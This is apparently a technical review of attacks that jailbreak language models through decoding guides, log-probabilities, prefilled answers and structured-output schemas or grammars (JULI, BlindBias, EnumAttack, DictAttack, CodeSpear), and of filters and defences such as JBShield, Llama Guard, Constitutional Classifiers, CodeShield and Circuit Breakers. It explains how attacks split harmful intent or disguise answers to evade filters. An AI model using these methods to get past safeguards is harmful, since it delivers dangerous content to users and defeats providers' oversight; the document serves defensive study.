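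The attack depends heavily on the guide being fine-tuned. When an ordinary base model replaced the fine-tuned guide, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 36% against the 70B target and 40% against Llama-2-13B-Chat. A fine-tuned guide with only 1.3 billion parameters reached 74% against the 70B target.

Zhao and colleagues explain the attack by comparing safe and unsafe models on the same harmful answers. As the account of shallow alignment predicts, the two differ most over the first tokens. They become more alike as the answer gets longer, so the ratio in the formula moves towards 1 and the small models gradually lose their influence.

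The ASR in this study evidently counts many answers that contain little harm. Simply choosing the best sampling temperature gave the 70B model an ASR of 80% on AdvBench, but GPT-4 scored those answers at only 1.75 on average. In *JULI*, Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025) later retested weak-to-strong jailbreaking on four small open-weight models and got less favourable results, with average harm scores from 1.56 to 3.82 out of 5. Emulated disalignment scored higher on three of the four. The retest used different targets and, at least for its timing measurements, a guide of only one billion parameters, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that we shouldn't expect 99% from every pair of small models.

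### Attacks with a few log-probabilities

Customers of a hosted model usually can't see the full distribution, but some services return the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens because developers find them useful. Wang, Hu and Wagner say that current services usually return at most 20, and that Gemini returns five. LINT, an attack from 2023, needed the top 500.

JULI works with the log-probabilities of only the target's five most likely tokens at each step. Its guide is a small network, with fewer than 1% as many trainable parameters as the target, which the researchers trained on 100 harmful questions and answers. The network uses the target's log-probabilities to calculate a bias for each token, so the attacker doesn't need a second language model. The interface must be able to continue a partly written answer, because the attack software chooses each token itself.

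Five tokens are often enough because the target model already ranks harmful continuations highly. In several models, more than 85% of the tokens in a set of harmful answers were among the five most likely at their position. But this test gave the model the preceding part of the harmful answer each time, so it shows that the model could continue such an answer and gives little evidence of how often it would begin one.

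The table gives average scores for two of Google's 2025 models on AdvBench. The maximum harm score is 5, and the information score puts more weight on whether an answer contains specific, usable content. FlipAttack is a prompt attack that disguises the request by flipping its text.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro, harm | Gemini 2.5 Pro, information | Gemini 2.5 Flash, harm | Gemini 2.5 Flash, information |
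|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.02 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Short prefilled opening | 1.91 | 1.21 | 2.09 | 1.29 |
| FlipAttack | 2.52 | 1.38 | 3.13 | 1.33 |
| JULI | 4.19 | 3.19 | 2.52 | 1.74 |

JULI clearly did best on the Pro model. On Flash, FlipAttack had the higher harm score and JULI the higher information score. Wang, Hu and Wagner suggest that JULI works better on more capable models because it draws on the target's own knowledge. This is plausible, but results from two models from one company are not enough to establish it.

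The information score is probably the better measure of real harm. The researchers rated 120 answers by hand and compared their ratings with both scores using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa with the human ratings was 0.20 for the harm score and 0.53 for the information score, which is close to the 0.56 between the two human raters.

JULI also tests whether the small network had memorised harmful text. A version trained to choose tokens from its own output alone, without adding the target's log-probabilities, produced mostly gibberish. The usable content in JULI's answers therefore seems to come from the target.

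Log-probabilities can also help with prompt attacks. According to *Steering Away from Refusal*, refusals produce a very consistent pattern of probabilities at the first token. An attacker can use the distance from that pattern to judge which prompts are getting closer to succeeding. The paper reports an attack success rate above 90% on every open-source model tested. A provider that stopped returning log-probabilities would therefore hinder more than one kind of attack.

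### Attacks with sampled text and a prefilled answer

Even if a model's probabilities are withheld, anyone can estimate them by asking for the next word many times. If the target writes "Hey" in 12 of 100 attempts, the probability of that word is probably near 0.12. An attack would take many queries, since the attacker would have to repeat this at every token.

BlindBias, from September 2026, reduces that cost by estimating the distribution only where a local model predicts that the guide is needed. *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted JULI's network to do this. The attacker doesn't need weights or log-probabilities, but must be able to sample the target repeatedly and have it continue an answer the attacker has begun. The main version also needs a tokenizer to divide the returned text into tokens. The researchers trained a separate guide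 for each target.

They tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Zhipu's GLM-5, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 through commercial interfaces. None is among the strongest models of late 2026. For each measure, the table compares BlindBias with the best of four prompt attacks.

| Target and benchmark | Harm, BlindBias | Harm, best prompt attack | Information, BlindBias | Information, best prompt attack |
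|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, AdvBench | 4.29 | 4.11 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| GLM-5, HarmBench | 4.14 | 3.89 | 2.74 | 2.39 |
| GLM-5, SORRY-Bench | 3.83 | 4.45 | 2.50 | 2.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, AdvBench | 3.58 | 2.99 | 2.27 | 1.80 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, HarmBench | 3.57 | 2.62 | 2.39 | 1.68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, SORRY-Bench | 3.67 | 1.81 | 2.30 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-32B, AdvBench | 3.03 | 2.97 | 2.16 | 1.95 |
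| Qwen3-32B, HarmBench | 2.68 | 2.59 | 1.97 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3-32B, SORRY-Bench | 2.91 | 2.75 | 2.15 | 1.97 |
| Kimi K2.5, AdvBench | 3.42 | 4.25 | 2.49 | 2.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, HarmBench | 3.31 | 3.20 | 2.54 | 2.50 |
| Kimi K2.5, SORRY-Bench | 3.55 | 3.40 | 2.47 | 2.35 |

BlindBias came first in 20 of the 24 comparisons. FlipAttack beat it on both scores on SORRY-Bench with GLM-5. On Kimi K2.5, an attack that rewrites requests in formal logic had a much higher harm score on AdvBench. On Qwen3-32B, PAIR, in which one model repeatedly revises prompts for another, had a higher information score on HarmBench. Several of BlindBias's wins are by less than 0.1 and may not hold if the experiment is repeated. Its results are strongest on Gemini, where it led on every measure and by a large margin on SORRY-Bench.

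BlindBias relies on prefilled answers, while the four attacks it is compared with use only prompts. Prefills alone have done well against open-weight models, so part of BlindBias's advantage may come from the prefill rather than the guide. The comparison doesn't include a prefill-only attack or the models' scores with no attack. JULI's tests on Gemini 2.5 did include a short prefill, which did worse than JULI.

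The experiment has other limitations. The answers were at most 80 tokens long, closer to a paragraph than a full set of instructions. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged all the answers, including its own. The researchers also rejected samples that contained hidden reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about models that reason before they answer.

These attacks need a moderate number of calls for a single answer and a large number for many. On 100 AdvBench requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash, guiding every token took an average of 4,000 calls per answer and gave a harm score of 3.96. The selective version took 283 calls and scored 3.58. A prompt attack with a ready-made template may need only one call.

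A separate test on Qwen3-32B suggests that a provider can weaken the attack considerably, but not stop it, by withholding log-probabilities. With the true log-probabilities, the attack had a harm score of 4.06 and an information score of 3.08. With BlindBias's estimates, the scores were 3.03 and 2.16.

### Large changes at few positions

The selective version of BlindBias saves so many calls because its guide acts at very few positions, about 5% in the Gemini test, or about four in an 80-token answer. The researchers got the idea from comparing the next-token distributions of GLM-5 and Qwen3-32B before and after the guide's intervention. For each model, the KL divergence was small at most positions and large at a few. Wang, Hu and Wagner had found the same pattern with JULI, where the large changes usually fell at the beginnings of sentences.

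A guide can make a letter casual by changing only a few words. If it changes "Dear" to "Hey", the target will probably keep the rest casual without further help, as with the forced headline about the soup. The guide may have to act again at the sign-off, because "Yours sincerely" is so common that the target might still write it.

These measurements suggest that the target's own probabilities produce most of the harmful answer, and that some important positions come after the start. Training a model to recover only from a harmful opening might therefore leave it exposed to a guide that intervenes later.

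The researchers measured the guide's changes along answers that the attack had already pushed in a harmful direction, so the measurements don't show that safety alignment itself operates at only a few positions. After a harmful opening, the target's ordinary predictions may need little adjustment, but the same model could behave differently at those positions in an answer that began safely. The measurements also reflect what one trained guide changed, which may be more or less than an attack requires.

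Small changes can still add up. A guide that makes a token 2% more likely at each of 80 positions makes the whole sequence almost five times as likely, since 1.02^80 is about 4.9. In the Gemini test, the attack's harm score was about a tenth lower when the guide acted at only 5% of the positions. The two versions also used guides trained in different ways, so the skipped positions may not explain the whole difference.

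### Whether an attacker could simply fine-tune

The earlier objection that an attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model instead applies to guides as well as constraints. Zhao and colleagues report that training on just 100 harmful examples can almost destroy a model's alignment.

Their own comparison gives this objection some support, because an attacker who could either fine-tune a model directly or guide it would gain little from the guide. Directly fine-tuning three 13-billion-parameter models produced ASRs of 94% to 98% on AdvBench, while weak-to-strong jailbreaking produced 99% to 100%. The guided models usually had higher harm scores too, but on AdvBench the fine-tuned Vicuna-13B scored slightly higher than the guided one.

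The guide's main advantage is that the attacker fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model instead of one with 70 billion. But two small models then have to run alongside the target for every token, which adds about 20% to the computation in this case. The target only has to be fine-tuned once, so fine-tuning it takes less computation overall for someone who wants a lot of text. A person with the hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model can also probably find a way to fine-tune it.

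The objection is therefore mostly right about open-weight models, particularly small ones. It does not apply to JULI or BlindBias when the target is a hosted model whose weights the attacker can't change. It also does not apply to a dishonest host who must leave the weights unchanged.

### Guides and masks compared

| | Hard mask | Soft guide |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | A forbidden token never appears | Every token remains possible |
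| Fluency | Can commit the model to a text it would rarely complete | Takes the target's own preferences into account, but can distort them at high strength |
| Access | A structured-output feature, or control of the decoder | Control of the decoder, or an interface that continues a partly written answer and returns either log-probabilities or many samples |

A mask that leaves only "Hey" will produce "Hey" every time, while the guide in the earlier example reaches 97% at power 2. If a letter contained ten such choices and they were independent, all ten would be casual only about 71% of the time. An attacker who needs a particular word in a particular place, such as a supplier's name, will do better with a mask. An occasional refusal may not matter to an attacker who wants a long harmful answer in any wording, because they can try again.

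A guide usually does less damage to the prose, because an improbable token needs a large ratio to overtake a probable one. But the ratio can be very large for tokens that are unlikely in both small models. Suppose the misspelling "Heyy" has a probability of 1 in 100,000 in the target, 1 in 1,000 in the casual model and 1 in a million in the formal model. The ratio is 1,000. At power 1, "Heyy" still appears less than 2% of the time, but at power 2 it appears about 86% of the time. A stronger guide can therefore turn a text into nonsense. When Wang, Hu and Wagner tried emulated disalignment on a small Qwen model, its harm score fell to 1.26, from 3.04 with no attack. This effect may be the reason, though a poor choice of settings could also explain the drop.

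For hosted models, access probably matters more than either of these. A customer can send a mask in one request through an ordinary structured-output feature, but using a guide requires building the answer piece by piece through an interface that accepts prefilled text. Anthropic's newer models still accept a schema but no longer accept prefills, so neither JULI nor BlindBias would work on them as described.

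## What filters on prompts, constraints and answers can see

A filter works outside the decoder, so it can block an answer even when a mask prevents the model from refusing. It protects only hosted models, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. What a filter can catch depends first on its input, and a provider can give it the prompt, the constraint, both together, or the answer.

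### The prompt

In EnumAttack, the harmful request is in the schema and the prompt is a bland sentence. A filter that reads only the prompt x will treat it the same way whatever schema S comes with it:

P(flag | x, harmful S) = P(flag | x, harmless S)

The prompt filter can therefore catch the attack only by also blocking harmless requests that use the same sentence. A more capable filter would have the same problem.

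Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) describe JBShield, a prompt filter that examines the target model's hidden states. They pair harmful prompts with harmless ones, take the difference between each pair's hidden states at the last token, and find the single direction that accounts for most of the difference. They treat this direction as the model's representation of harmful content. A second direction, found by comparing jailbreak prompts with plainly harmful ones, represents the push towards compliance. JBShield flags a prompt that activates both. In tests with nine prompt attacks and five open-weight models, its accuracy averaged 95%.

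Zhang and colleagues, who developed EnumAttack, tested JBShield on Llama-3.1-8B. They sent five kinds of jailbreak as ordinary prompts and then moved the same material into a schema. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

| Jailbreak | As a prompt, no filter | As a prompt, JBShield | In a schema, no filter | In a schema, JBShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts shared online | 48.9% | 0.85% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
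| Request split into parts (DrAttack) | 65.9% | 0% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Indirect clues (Puzzler) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | 2.7% | 0% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Base64 encoding | 8.4% | 0.82% | 67.9% | 67.9% |

JBShield stopped nearly every prompt attack but had no effect on the schema attacks. Some individual figures are weak evidence because Puzzler had only 20 requests and the judge could not interpret Zulu or Base64. But the last two columns match exactly, as expected if the harmful part never reaches the filter.

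JBShield also takes its reading before the model has written anything, so the text that the mask will force is not yet in the context. A similar reading taken during the answer might well detect it.

Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates of 95.8% to 100% on AdvBench for nine models under JBShield. Three of these are hosted models whose hidden states outsiders can't read, so the results for those three are presumably based on the prompt being harmless rather than on running the filter directly.

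If the provider describes the schema in the model's instructions, a prompt filter would also see that description, provided it is placed where it reads the assembled instructions and not only the customer's message.

### The constraint

Zhang and colleagues next gave the schema to Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's small classifier for harmful text. EnumAttack's average ASR on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 95.8% to 7.9%. The filter works because EnumAttack has to write the harmful request into the schema in plain words. The same requests succeeded about 21% of the time when sent as ordinary prompts, so an attacker facing only this filter would do better without the schema.

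The protection was weaker on SORRY-Bench, where 15% to 17% of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 3% to 8% on the other four benchmarks. Detection also varied somewhat by classifier. On AdvBench, GPT-4o detected all of EnumAttack's schemas, Llama Guard 97.7% and OpenAI's Moderation service 90.2%.

A schema filter of this kind checks for harmful words, so it misses harmful constraints that contain none. A filter on the constraint could stop CodeSpear, the code-grammar attack by Zhang, Lu and Li, only by rejecting Python's grammar. The choice list with a single coffee supplier would also pass the schema filter.

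Checking schemas need not add much overhead. Ferguson and colleagues note that compiling a schema already adds some delay, and a provider could inspect the schema at that point and store the result with the compiled version. The provider would then need to inspect a schema only once, even if a company sent it a million times, but an attacker who changes the schema with each request would trigger a new inspection every time.

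### The prompt and the constraint together

Zhang and colleagues designed their second attack, DictAttack, to get past filters that check only one part of the request. It splits the harmful intent between the prompt and the schema so that neither looks harmful alone. Without a schema filter, its average attack success rate ranged from 94.3% to 99.5% across GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2025. With Llama Guard checking the schema, it ranged from 92.7% to 97.8%.

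The second range is a calculation. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the filter flagged the attack on AdvBench, which was 1.7% of the time, and then used

guarded ASR = (1 − detection rate) × unguarded ASR

Every guarded figure for DictAttack is about 98.3% of the unguarded one, on all five benchmarks. The filter therefore appears consistent across models and benchmarks because the same detection rate was applied throughout. This calculation also assumes that the filter is no more likely to flag an attack that would have worked than one that would have failed.

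*SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) runs a second model beside the target to check the prompt for a harmful passage or intention. The target prepares its answer in the meantime, and the service releases the answer once the second model reports no problem. With GPT-4 in both roles, this brought the average ASR of the prompt attacks they tried down to 5%. Zhang and colleagues adapted this defence to check the schema as well as the prompt, with GPT-4o as the second model. They also tried the two smaller classifiers.

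| Attack and what the filter reads | Llama Guard | OpenAI Moderation | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnumAttack, schema only | 97.7% | 90.2% | 100% |
| DictAttack, schema only (three versions) | 1.5–6.5% | 0% | 5.3–17.7% |
| DictAttack, prompt and schema | 28.6% | 0.2% | 24.2% |
| DictAttack spread over separate requests | 1.5% | 0% | 5.3% |

These are detection rates on AdvBench, so higher is better for the defender. The paper's headline result, an ASR of 75.8% against the joint filter, is 100% minus GPT-4o's detection rate of 24.2%.

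Zhang and colleagues present that headline result as the one against the strongest defence of this kind, but Llama Guard detected slightly more attacks, which would leave about 71% undetected. Their text also gives 18.5% as the SelfDefend-based filter's best detection rate on AdvBench, which would leave about 81% undetected, and they do not reconcile this with the 24.2% in their table. If the test used all 520 AdvBench requests, the gap between Llama Guard and GPT-4o is about 23 requests and could be due to chance. It seems safe to say that the joint filters based on language models missed roughly 70% to 80% of attacks.

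For a single request, a joint filter receives everything the customer sent, but it still has to interpret it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to schemas being too complex for current models to audit. But when GPT-4o was the target in these experiments, with no filter, it worked out the divided request and answered it 99.8% of the time. As an auditor, the same model recognised the request only a quarter of the time. It evidently could interpret the request, but usually didn't when asked for a verdict. An auditor might do much better if it worked out what the request would lead to before judging it, though this would take longer.

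DictAttack also needs a capable target model. With no filter, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 84% of the first 50 AdvBench requests under EnumAttack but only 24% under DictAttack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the model's inability to follow the divided request. A small filter may miss the attack for the same reason, so a capable model behind a small filter may be the worst combination for a provider.

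Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical version of this point in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed amount of computation to open. In one well-known design, the solver has to square a number repeatedly, and nobody knows how to do the squarings in parallel. Suppose an attacker puts a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle. A model that can compute for long enough to open it finds the instruction, but a filter that has to finish much sooner can't tell the puzzle from harmless random text. Ball and colleagues prove that, if such puzzles exist, some models have no fast prompt filter that works.

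The theorem shows that such models can exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. The theorem also doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model. But a schema is still an input, so the argument would also apply to a filter that reads the schema together with the prompt.

When an attack is spread over separate requests, a filter that inspects one request at a time again cannot see both parts together. Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to check the whole conversation instead, because the filter would have to reread up to 128,000 tokens at every turn without knowing when the second part might arrive. The figures in the last row of the table exactly match the lowest schema-only figures, so Zhang and colleagues may have reused those instead of running a new test.

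### Newer auditors on a related problem

GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 both date from 2024, so the detection rates may be a poor guide to what a filter built on a 2026 model would catch. The closest recent test covers harmful goals that a user splits across a conversation, without a schema. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) took 582 harmful tasks, each already broken into between three and thirteen innocuous-looking requests, and had a model play out the conversations. Other models then scored how suspicious each conversation looked as it progressed.

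With Gemma 4 26B as the auditor and false alarms limited to 10%, most set-ups caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful conversations. The auditor caught 78% when given only the model's latest message and 96% when given the whole conversation so far. Rereading the history is therefore feasible at this scale.

These results suggest that a newer auditor could score higher than the 2024 auditor's 24%, but they don't show what it would score on DictAttack. A single Gemma model wrote the answers and simulated the tools, and nobody adapted the requests to evade the auditors. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a good score doesn't measure resistance to a deliberate adversary. A false-alarm rate of 10% would be far too high for a filter that blocks traffic automatically.

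### The answer

An answer filter can check the model's output for harm without identifying whether the harmful intent came from the prompt, a schema, a code grammar or a guide. This makes the answer the most promising place to catch attacks that the other filters miss.

Zhang and colleagues say that output checks are slow, costly and prone to false alarms, and that OpenAI and Google often omit them for these reasons. They also argue that a filter that checks only the finished text cannot distinguish an attack from legitimate safety testing, because both can produce a record of exactly the same form, with a harmful question and a model's answer to it. The filter therefore either blocks honest research or lets the attack through.

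This is a good argument against filters that try to infer the author's purpose, but a filter can instead assess how dangerous the text is, whoever asked for it. If a record contains working instructions for a weapon, a provider has reason to withhold it from an unknown customer, even if that customer is a researcher. Such false alarms would affect a small group of researchers, and the provider could give vetted testers separate access. A record of a refusal would pass because it contains nothing dangerous.

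Zhang and colleagues' measurements also depend on a model recognising harm in a finished answer. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classified nearly all of the answers that DictAttack produced as harmful. The same model could presumably have blocked many of them as a filter. The judge's task was easier than a filter's, however, because it was checking for a known harmful intent and the attacker had no reason to disguise the answers from it.

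Disguised answers are a serious problem for answer filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks on an earlier Anthropic system that filtered prompts and answers separately. Attackers got the model to write in riddles or to replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. Some answers made sense only to a reader who also had the prompt. Such disguises can also make the model less accurate. In two attacks of this general type, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% in one and 32% in the other.

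Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer alongside the prompt while the model is writing. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. That is about half as many per attempt, but the counts are too small to give a reliable ratio. For structured output, the same reasoning suggests that the filter should also read the schema, in case the answer can't be understood without it.

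Their final system begins with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the target model's hidden-state values at each token. Unlike JBShield, the probe also runs while the model answers, so any forced text would already be in the model's context. When the probe's score is high, the system passes the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two results. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on this version and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. None of them found a method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and did not include attacks through schemas.

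Some harm is not visible in the answer, as with the tampered coffee order. Ball and colleagues prove that in such cases no efficient filter can separate harmful answers from safe ones, even if it computes for longer than the model. They note that this result matters only where harm is hard to assess, such as in a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. They say an answer filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

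### Delay, cost and false alarms

A prompt or schema filter can run while the target is preparing its answer, so users may not notice it. In SelfDefend's tests, over 95% of normal prompts had no added delay in three of the four set-ups. An answer filter can't finish before the answer does. It can check the text in batches as the model writes, as Anthropic's does, but it may then have to cut the answer off partway. A chat user would see a sentence break off, while a program expecting output that follows a schema would get incomplete JSON, which the developer has to plan for.

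Filters take much longer to reach a verdict when they also write out their reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports about 70 milliseconds for a verdict alone and 2,800 for a verdict with written reasoning. Users would notice the longer delay on every request, which is a problem if auditors need to reason to detect a harmful request that has been split into parts.

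Running the larger classifier only on suspicious traffic saves computation. In Anthropic's final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to this classifier, and the whole system used roughly a fortieth as much computation as the single filter that read everything.

False alarms are a harder problem because harmless requests far outnumber attacks. Suppose a service receives a million structured requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 98 of them. If the filter also flags 1% of harmless requests, it will block about 10,000 of them. If it flags 0.05%, it will block about 500. Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended on January 1, 2026, so the lower rate is achievable for a narrow set of topics. Zhang and colleagues' table of detection rates doesn't show how often the filters flagged harmless schemas, so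 we can't tell whether the filter that stopped EnumAttack would block too many legitimate requests for a provider to use.

An average block rate can also hide differences between users. In tests of the first version of Anthropic's system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the filters blocked a further 3.4% of chemistry-related questions that the model itself had not refused. A chemist would encounter these blocks far more often than the average customer.

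Filters may also flag a conversation for its harmful topic when the model has done nothing harmful. Pramod and colleagues altered copies of their harmful conversations so that the model refused at the first harmful step. Most of the auditors told to judge the model's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. Blocking a refusal does little damage in itself, but each flag takes up a reviewer's time and may count against a customer who received nothing harmful.

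## Keeping a model safe under a constraint

A filter helps only if someone runs it and it detects the harm. Other defences change the model so that it can write something safe when a constraint prevents it from refusing, or change the decoder so that the model can always refuse. Developers can also limit who writes the constraints and check each answer before their software acts on it.

### Training a model to write harmless code

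CodeSpear, the attack that uses a standard code grammar, works because models learn to refuse in prose, which the grammar excludes. Zhang, Lu and Li propose a defence, CodeShield, that teaches the model to respond instead with honeypot code, a valid program that has nothing to do with the request. The name comes from the decoy systems that security teams set up to attract intruders.

The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO) and has four steps:

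1. Collect malicious coding requests. The researchers found 744 in an existing safety dataset and had a language model expand them to 2,000.
2. For each request, obtain a refusal in prose, a malicious program that the target model itself wrote under a grammar, and five harmless programs drawn at random from a public collection of code.
3. Form pairs that rank the refusal above each harmless program, and each harmless program above the malicious one. This gives ten pairs per request, or 20,000 in all.
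4. Train the model on the pairs, and also on 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve its general ability.

For each pair, DPO reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ( s(better) − s(worse) ), where s(y) = β × log( p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x) )

Here p_old is the original model, p_new is the model in training, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

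The model does not need to detect whether a grammar is active. Suppose it has only three possible answers to a malicious request, and the first token determines which one it writes.

| Answer | Before training | Before, under the mask | After training | After, under the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in prose | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Harmless program | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.97 |
| Malicious program | 0.027 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

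Without a grammar, the model refuses 97% of the time both before and after training, so an ordinary safety test would show no difference. Under the grammar mask, the outcome depends entirely on how the model ranks the two programs, and training that only ranks refusals above malicious code doesn't compare those programs with each other.

Zhang, Lu and Li tested CodeShield on three small open-weight models from 2024. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) under a Python grammar. The middle column gives results for the refusal-only training described earlier, which used the same malicious requests.

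| Model | Original | Refusal-only training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.11% | 77.39% | 5.57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.28% | 45.53% | 5.61% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 66.74% | 46.64% | 7.87% |

The share of answers whose code did what the attacker asked fell to between 2% and 3.5%. CodeShield also made the models safer without a grammar, but Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful content for 22.6% of those requests, so an attacker would do better against that model with the grammar switched off.

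### Why the harmless code has to vary

A simpler scheme would teach the model to write one fixed output, such as an empty program or a comment explaining its refusal, but whoever writes the grammar can forbid that output. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini fell back on empty code, which had this weakness. When the researchers removed Python's "pass" statement from the grammar, GPT-5-mini's ASR on RMCBench rose from 53% to 64%.

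Pairing each request with five unrelated harmless programs teaches the model that almost any harmless code is an acceptable answer. To block all such code, the attacker would have to ban loops, functions and other structures that a malicious program also needs. In tests on the two Qwen models, the attack success rate tended to fall as the number of harmless programs per request rose from one to ten, while performance on ordinary coding tasks hardly changed.

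The researchers also tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it. For each request, a language model read the target's answer, tightened the grammar to exclude any harmless code it found, and tried again, for up to ten rounds. ASR rose in four of six comparisons and fell in the other two. The highest ASR was 12.6%, for Qwen2.5-7B on RMCBench, up from 7.9%.

This is encouraging, but the test was weaker than a determined attack. It counted only the last round's answer, whereas a real attacker would keep a success from any round. If each round had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one of ten rounds would succeed 57% of the time. The true figure isn't reported, but it is probably much lower because a request that fails once is likely to fail again.

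The attacker in this test also only removed options, but a grammar can force text too, as EnumAttack does with a schema. A grammar that dictated the first lines of a malicious program would test whether the model can still turn to something harmless. CodeShield's harmless examples are complete programs, so they don't train the model to recover from a bad start. The recovery training that Qi and colleagues used against prefilled answers might do so, and there is no obvious reason a developer couldn't combine it with CodeShield.

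### What CodeShield costs

The researchers measured the loss in coding performance with pass@1, the share of programming problems a model solves on its first attempt, averaged over two standard benchmarks.

| Model | Original | Refusal-only training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 68.60% | 65.43% | 66.94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.29% | 44.93% | 51.53% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 53.70% | 45.15% | 46.92% |

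Zhang, Lu and Li call the drop in performance acceptable. That is generous for LLaMA3-8B, whose score fell from 53.70% to 46.92%, meaning it solved about one-eighth fewer problems than before. Refusal-only training did slightly worse on all three models, so most of the loss probably comes from safety training in general rather than from the harmless code. The 40,000 ordinary coding tasks may also hide some of the damage, and are probably why Qwen2.5-7B improved.

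Both collections consist of ordinary programming exercises, so they would reveal a model that had started writing unrelated code at random, but not one that wrote it only in response to legitimate requests that look suspicious.

### A refusal that the user cannot recognise

Unrelated code is an acceptable response to an attacker, but it can mislead a user whose honest request the model has misjudged. Suppose an administrator asks for a script that checks which of her company's computers accept remote logins. The model takes this for preparation for an attack and, because her software applies a Python grammar, writes a program that converts temperatures. If she reads the program, she will be puzzled and ask again. If her software runs it automatically, it will finish without an error, and the software may report the check as complete.

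A user would notice an empty program more easily, and a comment saying that the model declined would be clearer still. But an attacker can write a grammar that excludes either one, because the attacker can also recognise any refusal in the answer's text that is plain to the user.

Unrelated code therefore seems acceptable as a last resort, but not as the usual response. A developer could add a level to the ranking, so that the model prefers a refusal in prose, then a comment explaining the refusal, then unrelated code, and malicious code last. Most honest users apply a standard grammar, which allows comments, so they would get an explanation. Only someone who had removed comments from the grammar would get unrelated code. Zhang, Lu and Li did not test such a ranking. A hosted service could do better by reporting the refusal outside the generated text, where no grammar applies.

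### Circuit Breakers

Circuit Breakers trains a model to divert its hidden states when they begin to resemble those that accompany harmful text. In ordinary use, the answer then breaks off. A schema masks the end-of-text token, so the model cannot end its answer early, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the defence can only lower the quality of the rest of the answer.

On the first 50 requests in AdvBench, they compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a public version trained in this way. The attacks included AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated method for writing jailbreak prompts.

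| Attack | Original model | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo, prompt only | 82% | 6% |
| EnumAttack, schema only | 84% | 32% |
| DictAttack, prompt and schema | 24% | 14% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo prompt with EnumAttack schema | 94% | 78% |

The defence helped a good deal against a prompt or a schema alone, but did little when the attacker used both. Each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points, so the figures are rough, but the gap between 16 and 39 successes is too large to be chance.

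Zhang and colleagues suggest that the disguised prompt keeps the harmful hidden state from forming, so the defence has nothing to act on, and the schema then commits the model to an answer. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment measured only the model's answers, not its hidden states. The experiment also covered only one small model, which could seldom follow DictAttack's divided request anyway, so it can't support the paper's broader claim that DictAttack still works on many models with this defence.

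Circuit Breakers did not appear to harm normal use of structured output. The researchers tested 200 ordinary schemas in four groups of increasing difficulty, and the share of valid answers was the same in two groups, 2 points lower in one and 6 points higher in the hardest. But validity is a narrow test, because an object can match its schema and still contain nonsense.

### Keeping a refusal within reach

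Training decides what a model prefers among the tokens that the mask allows. The decoder could instead be built so that no constraint removes the option of refusing. Zhang and colleagues propose refusal tokens that a user's schema cannot mask. They offer this as a direction for future work and did not build it, but the change to the decoder is easy to state. Write ρ for a special token that means "I decline". At every step, the engine computes the usual mask C(w) and then adds ρ to it:

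C′(w) = C(w) ∪ { ρ }

If the model chooses ρ, the engine drops the constraint, lets the model explain itself in prose, and marks the answer as a refusal.

Allowing a special refusal opening, ρ, in the grammar would not work without retraining. Suppose a model begins a refusal 97% of the time after a harmful request, using ordinary words such as "I" or "Sorry". It gives ρ a probability of 0.01% and the openings of valid programs a total of 3%. A code grammar blocks the ordinary words, but this raises the probability of ρ to only about 0.3%. If the developer trains the model to begin every refusal with ρ, it still refuses 97% of the time under the same grammar.

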